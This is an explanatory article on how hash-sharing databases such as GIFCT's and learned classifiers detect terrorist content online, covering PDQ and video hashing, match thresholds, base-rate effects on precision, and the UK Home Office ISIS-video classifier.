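# Hash-sharing databases and learned classifiers for removing extremist content, and what their record implies for AI labs

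## Two ways to find extremist content automatically

Terrorist and violent extremist content is material that promotes, celebrates or gives instructions for terrorist or extremist violence. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about its exact limits, but most definitions include recruitment videos, attackers' manifestos and livestreams of killings. Online platforms search for this material with two kinds of software. One compares each upload with a list of fingerprints of items that somebody has already judged extremist. The other is a statistical model, trained on labelled examples, that estimates whether an item nobody has judged is extremist. The best-known shared list belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that began in 2017 as a joint project of Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. Large platforms mostly train their own models,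 and many others buy ready-made moderation tools.

### Why platforms automate

The most obvious reason to automate the search for extremist content is volume. Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells, in *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online*, cite estimates that every minute Facebook users share 694,000 stories and YouTube users upload more than 500 hours of video. No workforce could review it all. Facebook alone took down more than 56 million items of terrorist propaganda in 2022.

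Speed matters as well. The usual example is the March 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the gunman broadcast live on Facebook. According to Macdonald and colleagues, the broadcast drew fewer than 200 views while it ran, and the first user report reached Facebook 29 minutes after it began, 12 minutes after it ended. By then somebody had posted a link to a copy on the message board 8chan. Over the next 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed another 300,000 after they had appeared. Human reviewers probably could not have done that unaided.

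Under a 2021 EU regulation, national authorities can order a hosting company to remove a specific terrorist item within one hour. Because the authority has already found the item, the order does not in itself require the platform to search. But Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach argue in *Algorithmic content moderation* that the short deadlines in earlier German and EU rules effectively force companies to automate. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, now directly recommends that service providers use fingerprint matching to detect terrorism content. The recommendation appears in its *Statement* (2025), a consultation document to which it added its decisions on 16 November 2026. The measure still has to go through a parliamentary process.

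### From upload to appeal

The sequence is much the same for both methods. When a user uploads a video, the platform's software computes either a hash (a short string that serves as the file's fingerprint) or a score. If the hash is close enough to one on the list, or the score is high enough, the system either acts at once or queues the video for a human reviewer. The reviewer applies the platform's rules to the video in context and leaves it up, removes it, restricts it or acts against the account. The user should then be told the decision and the reason for it, and can appeal. Macdonald and colleagues endorse the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for content moderation, under which people who had no part in the original decision should hear the appeal.

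GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* gives the steps in this order, with a human reviewing each match before any action. It adds that a new hash in the database triggers no automatic action on other members' platforms. Each member decides for itself what to do.

Members do sometimes choose to skip human review. Gorwa and colleagues point out that Facebook insisted in 2016 that it would send matches to review and not block them automatically, yet its statements after Christchurch revealed hundreds of thousands of automatic blocks based on the shared database. GIFCT's description is still accurate, since the member does the blocking and the database only supplies the hash.

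Learned models work under a similar split. In Facebook's policy series *Hard Questions*, Bickert and Fishman (2018) described a tool that scored posts for likely support of ISIS or al-Qaeda. Reviewers saw the highest-scoring posts first. Facebook removed a post without review only when the tool was so confident that the company expected it to be more accurate than its reviewers, and it did not begin these automatic removals until its appeals process covered terrorism takedowns. Gorwa and colleagues find the comparison with reviewers strange, because one would expect specialist reviewers' decisions to be the standard for measuring the tool's accuracy. The comparison makes sense only if Facebook checked both against a better standard, such as the joint verdict of several specialists, and the *Hard Questions* article does not mention one.

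### Copies and categories

Matching checks whether an item is a copy of something already judged, while classification assesses whether a new item belongs to a category. Gorwa and colleagues illustrate matching with the question "is this file depicting the same image as that file?" and classification with "Is this text hate speech?"

With matching, a person or a review process decides that a video is extremist before its hash goes on the list, and the software only finds that video again. The hash doesn't represent what the video means or why anyone objected to it. With classification, there may be no earlier decision about the item. People have labelled other items, a training procedure has extracted statistical patterns from them, and the model applies those patterns to the new item. Both methods depend on people, who find and list individual items for matching and collect and label a large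 set of examples for classification.

Matching therefore cannot find a new propaganda video until somebody has identified it, though this need not happen on the platform itself. Facebook testified that it tracked propaganda as ISIS and al-Qaeda released it, with help from outside experts, and added it to its matching systems before anyone had tried to upload it. A classifier can flag a video that no expert has come across, but it can also generalise wrongly. *Hard Questions* (Bickert and Fishman, 2017) gives the example of a photo of an armed man waving an ISIS flag, which might be recruiting material or an illustration for a news story.

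Matching has the same problem with context. Google's *Four steps we’re taking today to fight terrorism online*, published in June 2017, observed that a video of an attack may be news reporting when the BBC broadcasts it and glorification when somebody else uploads it. If the video's hash is on the list, matching will correctly identify both uploads as copies, but it can't determine that only the second breaks the rules and should be removed.

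The two methods overlap somewhat. Platforms mostly use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when an image still looks similar, so being a copy is a matter of degree. Gorwa and colleagues mention photos taken milliseconds apart, which are different images that a matching system should still treat as alike, and face recognition, which learns general patterns from many faces in order to match particular ones. Even in these cases, a reviewer can compare a match with the particular listed item that triggered it, as long as the company that listed the original still keeps it, whereas a classifier's score doesn't correspond to any single item the reviewer could check.

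Neither method determines what a platform does with the content it finds. The platform can delete it or only flag it. YouTube's copyright system, Content ID, works by matching, and it lets rights holders choose between taking a video down and collecting a share of its advertising revenue.

### Reports and account behaviour

Two other sources often feed the same review queue. The first is user reports. Google wrote in 2017 that many user flags were inaccurate, but that reports from the expert organisations in YouTube's Trusted Flagger programme were accurate more than 90 per cent of the time. The regulator Ofcom (2026) announced in October that X, formerly Twitter, had submitted its first quarterly report on how it responds when users flag suspected hate and terror content.

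The second is the behaviour of accounts. In *Using AI to monitor the internet for terror content is inescapable*, Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells list signals such as the age of an account, an abnormal volume of posts and the use of unrelated trending hashtags. They compare this approach to spam detection because it ignores what a post contains. In 2017 Bickert and Fishman described Facebook algorithms that "fan out" from a known terrorist page or profile, using signals such as whether an account is friends with many accounts that Facebook has disabled for terrorism. Such signals can justify a closer look at an account's posts, but they are not evidence that any particular post breaks a rule.

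These channels mix in daily use, so it is difficult to credit a result to one of them. Bickert and Fishman said in 2018 that terrorist content reported by users stayed on Facebook for 43 hours in the first quarter of that year and 18 hours in the third. They credited much of the improvement to the scoring tool, a classifier that put the reports in a better order so that reviewers reached the content sooner.

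### Counting mistakes

A false positive is an acceptable item that a system flags or removes, and a false negative is a violating item that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the rules. Recall is the share of violating items that the system flags. The base rate is the share of all items that violate the rules, before any screening. This rate is low for terrorist content. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) describes finding a "relatively small amount" of it on very large sites.

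The threshold is the cut-off at which a system treats an item as a match or a violation. For a classifier it is a minimum score, and for matching it is a maximum distance between two hashes. A looser threshold flags more items. The table compares a loose threshold with a strict one, using invented numbers for a platform that receives 1,000,000 uploads in a day, of which 1,000 violate its rules (a base rate of 0.1%).

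| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violating items flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Violating items missed (false negatives) | 100 | 400 |
| Acceptable items flagged (false positives) | 9,990 | 100 |
| Acceptable items left alone | 989,010 | 998,900 |
| Precision | 900 of 10,890, or 8% | 600 of 700, or 86% |
| Recall | 900 of 1,000, or 90% | 600 of 1,000, or 60% |

With the loose threshold, the system flags only 1% of the acceptable items, but about eleven in every twelve flagged items are acceptable because acceptable items far outnumber violations. If 100,000 of the million uploads were violations, the same error rates would produce 90,000 correct flags and 9,000 wrong ones, a precision of 91%. So a test on a sample in which extremist items are common can make a system look far more precise than it will be on a real stream of uploads.

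The better threshold depends on what happens to flagged posts. The loose one may be worth the extra review work if the platform has enough reviewers to check all of the nearly 11,000 posts it flags each day. If the system deletes flagged posts automatically, the loose threshold would take down almost 10,000 acceptable posts daily.

Companies often publish a different figure, the share of removed content that they found before any user reported it. Macdonald and colleagues put Facebook's figure for terrorism at roughly 98%. YouTube's *An update on our commitment to fight terror content online*, from summer 2017, put the share of violent extremist videos removed before a single human flag at over 75%. This figure measures neither precision nor recall. At the strict threshold in the table, if reviewers discard the 100 false positives and users report 6 of the 400 missed items, the platform removes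 606 items, 600 of which it found itself. It can truthfully announce a rate of 99% while the other 394 missed items stay up.

### The shared database and the founding of GIFCT

The four companies announced their joint list on 5 December 2016 (Kokalitcheva, *Big Social Media Companies Team Up to Combat Terrorist Content*, 2016). They were under pressure in both Europe and the United States. Gorwa and colleagues trace the cooperation to the EU Internet Forum, where European officials had been meeting the companies since 2015, and to a 2016 EU code of conduct on hate speech. The Jakarta Post (*Tech companies move to target terrorist propaganda online*, 2016) reported that the plan was also meant to avert proposed US federal legislation.

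Under the joint statement in Google's *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*, the companies would share hashes of only the "most extreme and egregious" images and videos they had removed, those most likely to break every company's rules. Each company would choose what to contribute, check matches against its own definition of terrorist content, and run its own appeals. They would not share information that identified users.

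On 26 June 2017 the same four companies announced GIFCT. Their joint statement, which Microsoft (2017) published, said they would work together to "refine and improve" the hash database. On machine-learning classification, they committed only to exchanging best practices, not to sharing their models.

Companies were developing those models quickly at the time. In the same month, Bickert and Fishman described Facebook's early experiments with text that the company had already removed for praising ISIS or al-Qaeda, and Google promised more engineers for new "content classifiers" at YouTube. By November 2018, Facebook was using its scoring tool.

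GIFCT started as a project of its founders. According to its *About* page, the decision to make it an independent organisation came in September 2019, six months after Christchurch. By GIFCT's count, it had 39 members and about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025. X left that year, and the AI developer Anthropic joined.

The cause of a failure is rarely obvious, because the same companies run both methods, write the rules, set the thresholds and hear the appeals. Suppose a platform deletes a news report because it contains a clip from an ISIS video. The hash may have matched the clip correctly, but the company that listed the clip may have chosen badly, the platform may have skipped human review, or nobody may have read the appeal. If a classifier had flagged the same report, the fault might lie in its training data or, again, in a decision to delete without human review. It helps an AI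 lab to separate the strengths and failures of matching and classification as techniques from those of the institutions that run them. A lab that borrows either technique takes on its technical limits, but it could repeat or avoid the institutional failures.

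## How the GIFCT database recognises a known item

The GIFCT database holds hashes and labels but no images or videos, so the kind of hash determines which copies a platform can find. GIFCT accepts cryptographic hashes, such as MD5 and SHA-256, which match exact copies of a file, and perceptual hashes, such as PDQ and TMK, which also match copies that look much the same.

### Exact copies and altered copies

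A cryptographic hash function computes a fixed-length string from the bytes of a file, 128 bits long for MD5 and 256 for SHA-256. If a single bit of the file changes, about half the bits of the hash change, in no recognisable pattern. Cole (2026), in *Similarity at scale*, calls this the avalanche effect. Two files with the same SHA-256 hash are, for all practical purposes, identical. If the hashes differ, the files may have nothing in common or may be the same video saved at slightly different quality, and comparing the hashes can't distinguish these cases.

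Cryptographic hashing has a serious limitation on social media because platforms routinely recompress uploads, which changes the hash. Someone who downloads a propaganda clip from one service and posts it on another will usually change its hash without trying to.

A perceptual hash function works from the picture a viewer would see, so recompressing a file barely changes its hash. In *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, Thorley (2023), then GIFCT's director of technology, writes that cryptographic hashes have very high precision and low recall, while perceptual hashes have somewhat lower precision and higher recall. Precision here means accuracy in finding copies of the listed item, not in finding violations.

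Cryptographic hashes are also faster to compute than perceptual ones. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, timed both kinds on a laptop using files from Australian police investigations. MD5 took under 0.02 seconds for 90% of the files, while PDQ took up to about 0.08 seconds. A platform can therefore check for exact copies first and run the slower comparison only on files that don't match.

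### How PDQ reduces an image to 256 bits

Facebook, now Meta, released PDQ as open-source software in August 2019. According to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), the company built PDQ from scratch but drew heavily on an older algorithm called pHash. The documentation for an independent version of PDQ, on the software site pkg.go.dev, divides the calculation into five steps.

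The software first shrinks the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels. It then replaces each pixel's colour with a single brightness value, a weighted average of red, green and blue. Next it blurs the result and shrinks it again, to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes most of the fine detail and most traces of compression.

The fourth step is a discrete cosine transform. Any grid of brightness values is a sum of wave patterns, some broad (one side of the picture lighter than the other) and some fine (narrow stripes). The transform computes how strongly each pattern is present. If p(x, y) is the brightness at column x and row y, the coefficient for the pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is, up to a constant factor,

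c(u, v) = Σ p(x, y) · cos[πu(2x + 1)/128] · cos[πv(2y + 1)/128],

where the sum runs over all 4,096 squares of the grid. PDQ keeps the coefficients for 16 low values of u and 16 low values of v, which makes 256, and discards the finer patterns.

Finally, the software finds the median of the 256 coefficients. It writes a 1 for each coefficient above the median and a 0 for each of the others, so half of the 256 bits are ones. The bits fit into 64 hexadecimal characters.

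Comparing each coefficient with the median makes the hash stable under many ordinary changes. Raising a picture's contrast increases all the coefficients and their median in proportion, so the bits stay nearly the same. Recompression mostly disturbs the fine patterns that PDQ has already discarded. Cropping does more damage because it shifts and stretches everything in the frame, which alters the broad patterns too.

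PDQ also computes a quality score from how much the brightness varies across the 64 by 64 grid. A black frame or a blank wall scores low. The coefficients of such an image are all so small that trivial differences decide which of them exceed the median, so a platform does better to ignore its hash.

### When two hashes match

The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of positions at which they differ. The strings 10110010 and 10100011 differ at the fourth and eighth positions, so their distance is 2. Cole shows PDQ distances for several versions of one picture. Compressing it to a fifth of its file size changed 2 of the hash's 256 bits, shrinking it by 75% changed 10, adding noise to 40% of the pixels changed 14, and cropping it by 10 pixels changed 18. The hash of a different picture was 120 bits away from the original's.

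Meta's documentation, as quoted on pkg.go.dev, recommends counting two hashes as a match when the distance between them is 31 bits or less. All four altered versions count as matches, the cropped one with 13 bits to spare. The different picture is 89 bits over the limit.

Dalins and colleagues give the cut-off as 30. The discrepancy hardly matters, because PDQ distances are nearly always even. When both strings contain 128 ones, the number of positions with a 1 only in the first string equals the number with a 1 only in the second, so the total number of differing positions is even. When Dalins and colleagues tested format changes (such as saving a JPEG as a PNG), about 95% of the images kept the same hash, another 5% moved by 2 bits, and none moved by 1.

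To see how safe a cut-off of 31 is, suppose that every hash were the outcome of 256 coin tosses. There are 2²⁵⁶ equally likely patterns of agreement and disagreement between two such strings, and C(256, k) of them contain exactly k disagreements. The chance of 31 or fewer is

[C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, 31)] / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ (9.6 × 10³⁹) / (1.16 × 10⁷⁷) ≈ 8 × 10⁻³⁸,

or about 1 in 10³⁷. Allowing only strings with 128 ones makes it smaller still, about 3 × 10⁻³⁸. If photographs behaved like coin tosses, no platform would ever see an accidental match.

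### Why real images collide more often

McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared each of about a million Flickr photographs with 50 others picked at random, giving about 50 million pairs. The average PDQ distance was 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8.2, almost exactly what random bits would produce. The cut-off of 31 is nearly twelve standard deviations below that average, yet the closest pair was only 10 bits apart.

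That pair may well be two versions of one photograph, since McKeown and Buchanan had removed only byte-identical duplicates. But among 12.5 million pairs of recompressed photographs, the closest pair was also nearer than the coin-toss model predicts. Its hashes differed by 64 bits, whereas the model would typically give a minimum in the mid-80s. The model therefore describes typical pairs well but badly underestimates the number of unusually close ones.

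PDQ keeps only the broad arrangement of light and dark in an image, and many different photographs share the same arrangement. Dalins and colleagues found that certain bits of the hash were 1 more often than expected by chance, especially within a collection of similar material such as passport photos, which show a head and shoulders against a flat background. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset, reports a similar problem with the 64-bit pHash, where one cluster of supposed duplicates consisted of centred objects on white backgrounds. PDQ should make this mistake less often because its 256-bit hash can distinguish such pictures better.

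Adding the same element to unrelated images also makes their hashes more similar. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border around every photograph, the average distance between the hashes of unrelated photographs fell from 128 bits to 123, and the closest pair was 54 bits apart. Propaganda from a single media outlet often carries the same logo or frame, so its images' hashes are probably slightly closer together than those of unrelated photographs.

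Recognition also depends on how far an altered copy's hash is from the original's. The table gives the median distances that McKeown and Buchanan measured on 250,000 photographs, converted into bits.

| Change to the photograph | Median PDQ distance from the original |
|---|---:|
| Saved as a JPEG at 30% quality | 2 |
| Enlarged to 150% | 6 |
| Reduced to a 96-pixel Windows thumbnail | 18 |
| Small watermark added in one corner | 24 |
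| 5% cropped from each edge | 84 |
| 30-pixel black border added | 102 |
| Mirrored | 128 |
| (Unrelated photograph, for comparison) | 128 |

At a cut-off of 31, PDQ reliably finds compressed or resized copies and finds most copies with a small watermark, but it misses most cropped or bordered ones. A mirrored copy is as far from the original as an unrelated picture, because mirroring reverses the sign of half the wave patterns and so flips about half the bits. People can make such changes innocently, for example by taking a screenshot, or on purpose to avoid detection. Larger watermarks make a copy harder to match. When Dalins and colleagues added an opaque logo a quarter as wide as the image's shorter side, just over half of the watermarked copies fell outside the cut-off.

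Raising the cut-off isn't a good remedy. *Beyond Hamming Distance* (McKeown, 2025) points out that if the distances between copies overlap with those between unrelated images, any cut-off trades false positives against false negatives. To catch half of the cropped copies in the table, a platform would need a cut-off of 84. Even under the coin-toss model, roughly one upload in a hundred would then falsely match one of 329,000 listed images.

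Each entry added to the list is another chance for a false match. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) gives the expected number of false matches per upload as Np, where N is the number of items on the list and p is the average probability of a false match per comparison. The paper tests fingerprinting methods at p = 10⁻⁷, which against a list of 329,000 images means about one false match for every 30 uploads. With that list, a platform that receives a million images a day and wants no more than one false match daily needs p to be about 3 × 10⁻¹². McKeown and Buchanan's 50 million pairs are too few, by a factor of several thousand, to show whether PDQ achieves that rate at 31 bits.

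The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the list. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, which used product photographs, near-copies accounted for most of the false matches. On an extremist-content list, the entries that cause the most errors would probably be images with simple layouts, such as a flag on a plain background. A platform can remove a few of those without changing the cut-off for the other entries.

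Looking up a perceptual hash takes more work than looking up a cryptographic one, because the software has to find close matches as well as exact ones. Multi-index hashing lets it do this without comparing the upload with the entire list. The software cuts each 256-bit hash into 16 pieces of 16 bits. It retrieves only the entries with at least one piece that differs from the upload's corresponding piece in no more than one position, then calculates the full distance for those entries. This finds every entry that differs from the upload in at most 31 positions, because 16 pieces with two or more differences each would make at least 32. With a cut-off above 31, the software could miss matches. If the pieces were evenly spread, a list of 329,000 images would leave about 1,400 candidates. The actual reduction in work may be smaller. Dalins and colleagues saw query times fall by about a third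 in their own implementation, with a larger benefit as the collection grew.

### Video and text

Facebook's researchers developed TMK+PDQF, the company's method for video, with academics from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia. The software first converts a video to 15 frames per second. It then runs the PDQ calculation on each frame without the last step, so each frame becomes 256 numbers instead of 256 bits. Finally, it averages these numbers over the whole video in two ways. A plain average takes up about one kilobyte, and a set of averages that weight the frames by sine and cosine functions of time takes up another 256 kilobytes.

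The plain average would be the same if the frames ran in reverse, whereas the weighted averages also reflect when things happen. The software first computes the cosine similarity of the two videos' plain averages, a score that is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and near 0 when they have nothing in common. If the score reaches the recommended 0.7, the software compares the weighted averages, whose score must also reach 0.7 for the videos to match.

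Dalins and colleagues tested this on 3,366 videos. Changing the format, halving the dimensions and lowering the bitrate left every video well within the matching thresholds. Removing the first five seconds caused only one extremely short video to fail. But adding a five-second title screen pushed most videos below 0.7 at both stages. This is surprising because five seconds should barely affect the average of a long video, yet the team could not confirm that longer videos did any better.

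Whole-video averages also work poorly for finding a short clip inside a longer video, such as 20 seconds of an ISIS video in a half-hour news programme. Meta's later method, vPDQ, hashes individual frames with ordinary PDQ. The version that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested samples one frame per second and scores the share of frames whose hashes are within 31 bits of a frame's hash in the other video. The 20 seconds could produce about 20 matching frames however long the programme is, but the platform would still have to decide how many matching frames are enough to count as a match.

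GIFCT hashes text only from PDFs, mainly attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda. Thorley identifies the method as TLSH, a locality-sensitive hash designed to give similar texts similar hashes. Hashes of this kind summarise how often short runs of characters occur, which works much better for a long document than for a post. Replacing one eight-letter word in a 60-character sentence can change ten of its 58 overlapping three-character runs, about a sixth. The same replacement in a 60,000-character manifesto changes ten out of nearly 60,000.

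Rewriting a manifesto sentence by sentence preserves its argument but removes most of its distinctive character runs. The runs that remain, such as "the" and "ing", appear in almost all English writing, so they do not help distinguish a paraphrase from an unrelated text.

### From one member's decision to another's

Suppose a moderator at a video platform finds an ISIS recruitment film and removes it under the platform's own rules. If the film also meets the taxonomy, GIFCT's written criteria for inclusion, the platform can compute the film's hashes and add them to the database, with labels for the type of content, the organisation behind it and the behaviour it involves, such as recruitment. GIFCT's staff can also create hashes for the database.

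A week later, somebody uploads a smaller, recompressed version of the film to a file-hosting service that is also a member. The service's software computes the new file's hashes and queries the database. The MD5 hash has no match, but the TMK+PDQF scores might be 0.95 and 0.9. Both are above 0.7, so the software flags the file and a reviewer opens it. The reviewer may remove the film, or may find that a researcher has stored it for study and that the service's rules permit this. The service makes the decision, because a database entry does not remove files. GIFCT also lets members record whether they agree with an entry.

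Not all GIFCT members have access to the database. A company must complete an information-sharing agreement and then follow a code of conduct. GIFCT names 23 companies and services that use the database or are connecting to it, among them YouTube, Discord, Dropbox, JustPaste.it and Zoom. They deal mainly with content that users upload. Anthropic, TikTok and GitHub, which all joined GIFCT in 2025, are not on that list.

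GIFCT's claim that nobody can reconstruct the original item from its hash is too strong for perceptual hashes. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that recover recognisable images from PDQ hashes and from those of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's image-matching system. Thorley acknowledged in 2023 that some hashing algorithms appeared vulnerable to reverse engineering with AI. Although a reconstruction is not the original file, the risk of one is a reason to restrict who can download the hash list.

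### What the database contained at the end of 2025

The database's roughly 2.4 million hashes correspond to only about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts from PDFs. That is nearly six hashes per item, probably for two main reasons. Members use different algorithms, so a single image may need MD5, PDQ and PhotoDNA hashes before every member can look for it. Each recompressed or slightly edited copy also has a new cryptographic hash, and often a slightly different perceptual one, even when GIFCT counts the copies as one visually distinct item.

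The database can shrink as well as grow. In March 2023 Thorley counted about 280,000 distinct images, 90,000 videos and the same 200 texts, so the number of videos has since fallen by about 11,000. Members sometimes withdraw hashes, for instance because they no longer have the original and cannot check the entry. A change in how GIFCT groups similar videos could also have contributed to the fall.

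About 92% of the hashes carry a behavioural label. Of these, 75.62% are labelled as glorifying terrorist acts, 16.02% as graphic violence, 6.29% as recruitment and instruction, and 2.07% as imminent and credible threats. Most of the database is therefore material that celebrates violence, where the uploader's intention matters a great deal. Manuals and threats, which are more likely to be objectionable whoever posts them, make up a small part.

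About 13% of the hashes have an incident label, which ties them to a particular attack. Some hashes have both kinds of label.

| Attack | Year | Hashes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Udaipur, India | 2022 | 119,764 |
| Christchurch, New Zealand | 2019 | 90,772 |
| Buffalo, United States | 2022 | 46,280 |
| Halle, Germany | 2019 | 32,258 |
| Odintsovo, Russia | 2025 | 6,652 |
| Memphis, United States | 2022 | 3,703 |
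| Eskişehir, Türkiye | 2024 | 1,378 |
| Volgograd, Russia | 2024 | 840 |
| Levittown, United States | 2024 | 757 |
| Glendale, United States | 2020 | 572 |
| Pirkkala, Finland | 2025 | 99 |
| Perry, United States | 2024 | 41 |
| Louisville, United States | 2023 | 3 |

These figures depend on how many versions circulated and how many of them members chose to hash, so they don't measure how serious an attack was. The Udaipur label, which covers a video of one person's killing, has more hashes than the Christchurch label. The Louisville attacker also streamed live, but that label has only three hashes. Members can add versions quickly. The Odintsovo attack took place on 16 December 2025, and its label had 6,652 hashes by the end of the month.

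### Tech Against Terrorism's list

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps platforms deal with terrorist use of their services, maintains a separate hash list. It draws on an archive of 53,990 verified files, from which the organisation says it has hashed 213,512 pieces of content. The list is evidently smaller than GIFCT's, but it is hard to say by how much, because a "piece of content" may be neither a hash nor a distinct item in GIFCT's sense. Adding the two totals could also count some videos twice, because the same video may be on both lists.

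The more important difference is who keeps the originals. GIFCT's members hold the items they have hashed and delete them when their retention periods end. Tech Against Terrorism keeps its own archive of originals, so it can recheck a disputed entry or rehash the whole collection when a better algorithm appears. GIFCT can do neither for an item no member has kept.

Tech Against Terrorism considers both lists small compared with those for child sexual abuse material, which often contain millions of hashes. It attributes the difference to decades of legal and institutional support for that work, and to terrorist content itself, which groups release irregularly through channels they control and whose status often depends on context. The organisation uses both human judgement and machine-learning classifiers to decide what belongs on its list. A hash list built this way can include items a classifier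 got wrong, and every platform that uses the list will then match them.

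## How a learned classifier judges a new item

A learned classifier can flag a video that is on no hash list. Its score depends on older items that people have labelled, and somebody has to decide how high a score justifies a review or a removal.

### Training on labelled examples

Suppose a company wants to find posts that support ISIS. It collects posts that its reviewers have judged and labels each one 1 (violating) or 0 (acceptable). A neural network turns each post into a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ that represent its wording, or the images and sound if it is a video. In the simplest design, the last step multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

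s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)).

The weights w and the constant b start at arbitrary values, so the first scores are meaningless. The training procedure compares each post's score s with its label and computes a penalty, which is −ln(s) for a violating post and −ln(1 − s) for an acceptable one. A violating post that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total penalty, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.3. The procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The company keeps some labelled posts out of training to test the finished model.

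This calculation does not use the company's written rules. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from what the items labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If most of the unsafe examples show the ISIS flag and few of the safe ones do, a newspaper photograph that shows the flag will also get a higher score. The usual remedy is to add newspaper photographs of the flag, labelled safe, to the training examples and retrain the classifier.

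Suitable examples are hard to get. Macdonald and colleagues note that the collection has to be large and representative of what users upload, that labelling it takes a lot of time, and that the model reflects the period when its data was collected. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist coded language, finds that datasets of radical content cover few ideologies and languages. One dataset it uses, Counter, contains English, French and Arabic texts, mostly jihadist or alt-right.

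A classifier for one group may also fail on another. Bickert and Fishman wrote in *Are We Winning the War On Terrorism Online?* that Facebook focused its newest tools on ISIS and al-Qaeda in 2017 because groups' propaganda differs in language and style. Macdonald and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with AI-generated examples. That could help balance the training data, but the invented propaganda will only be as realistic as the generating model's knowledge of the group allows.

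### From a score to a decision

A classifier might score ten posts, four of which violate the rules. The violating posts score 0.97, 0.91, 0.74 and 0.38, and the acceptable ones score 0.88, 0.55, 0.41, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03.

| Threshold | Violating posts flagged | Violating posts missed | Acceptable posts flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

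No threshold classifies all ten posts correctly, because one acceptable post (perhaps a news report that quotes ISIS at length) scores higher than two of the violating ones. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, but better training might separate the scores of the two groups.

Where to set the threshold for deletion depends on how bad each error is. Suppose leaving up a violating post does 1 unit of harm, deleting an acceptable post does 4, and the effort of a human review counts as 0.01. If a post has probability p of violating the rules, leaving it up does p units of harm on average and deleting it does 4(1 − p). A review counts as 0.01 whatever p is, assuming the reviewer is always right. The platform therefore does the least harm on average by leaving posts alone when p is below 1%, deleting them automatically when p is above 99.75%, and reviewing everything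 in between. A platform with no reviewers would delete posts when p is above 80%.

These costs are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones, but the result shows why a platform may want two thresholds for one classifier. Facebook's 2018 scoring tool worked this way, removing items automatically only when they scored at the very top of the range. According to Macdonald and colleagues, most classification tools only flag items for human review.

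The calculation needs a probability, though, and a classifier's score often isn't one, because training sets usually contain a much higher share of violations than real traffic does. Suppose half of the training examples were violations and, on such a mixture, 99% of items scoring 0.99 violate the rules, which is odds of 99 to 1. On a platform where only one upload in 10,000 violates the rules, the odds fall by a factor of 9,999, to 1 to 101. A score of 0.99 there means a probability of about 1%.

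### The Home Office tool and the base rate

In February 2018 the British government announced a classifier to detect ISIS videos, which it had developed with ASI Data Science, a London company. Flood (2018) reports that it cost the government £600,000 and that Amber Rudd, the Home Secretary, was considering a law to make its use compulsory. The model analysed picture and sound, and its developers trained it on more than 1,000 ISIS videos.

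The Home Office's announcement, *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, reports that the tool detected 94% of ISIS propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy" and that only 50 out of a million randomly selected videos would need additional human review. Fifty in a million is 0.005%, the difference between 99.995% and 100%, so "accuracy" most likely means the share of acceptable videos that the tool leaves alone. The false-alarm rate would then be 0.005%.

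A classifier's accuracy figure would mean very little if it were simply the share of all judgements that are correct. When one upload in a million is an ISIS video, a program that never flags anything is right 99.9999% of the time.

Precision follows from three quantities. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = b·r / [b·r + (1 − b)·f].

With r = 0.94 and f = 0.00005, a million uploads would give these results:

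| Base rate | ISIS videos | Found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 940 | 50 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 94 | 50 | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.94 | 50 | 1.8% |

If one in 10,000 uploads is an ISIS video, about a third of the videos the classifier flags are not ISIS videos. If one in a million is, a reviewer would open about 54 flagged videos for each ISIS video found. More than half of the flagged videos are ISIS videos only when they make up more than roughly one in 19,000 uploads.

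At the base rate in the middle row, the tool would flag 94 real ISIS videos, so the 50 videos sent for review can't be all of its flags. Either the government assumed that a random million videos contains almost no propaganda, or it counted only the false alarms. If some of the 50 were real propaganda, the false-alarm rate would be a little lower than 0.005% and the precision a little higher.

Even with the results in the worst row, some platforms could use the tool. The Home Office had small companies in mind. It had counted more than 400 platforms that ISIS supporters used in 2017, including 145 that they first used in the second half of the year. A site with 10,000 uploads a day would get one false alarm every two days, which one person can easily handle. But if one upload in a million were an ISIS video, that person would see a real one only about every hundred days, and might well have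 stopped looking carefully by then. If the site deleted flagged videos automatically, almost all the videos it removed would be innocent. The base rate could also rise sharply on the day that supporters started posting links there.

Both performance figures need some caution. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.005%, a tester would have to run the classifier on about 60,000 acceptable videos without a single false alarm. The announcement doesn't give the size of the test. The 94% figure presumably applies to videos that resemble those in the training set, and it could be lower for a new style of video or a different group.

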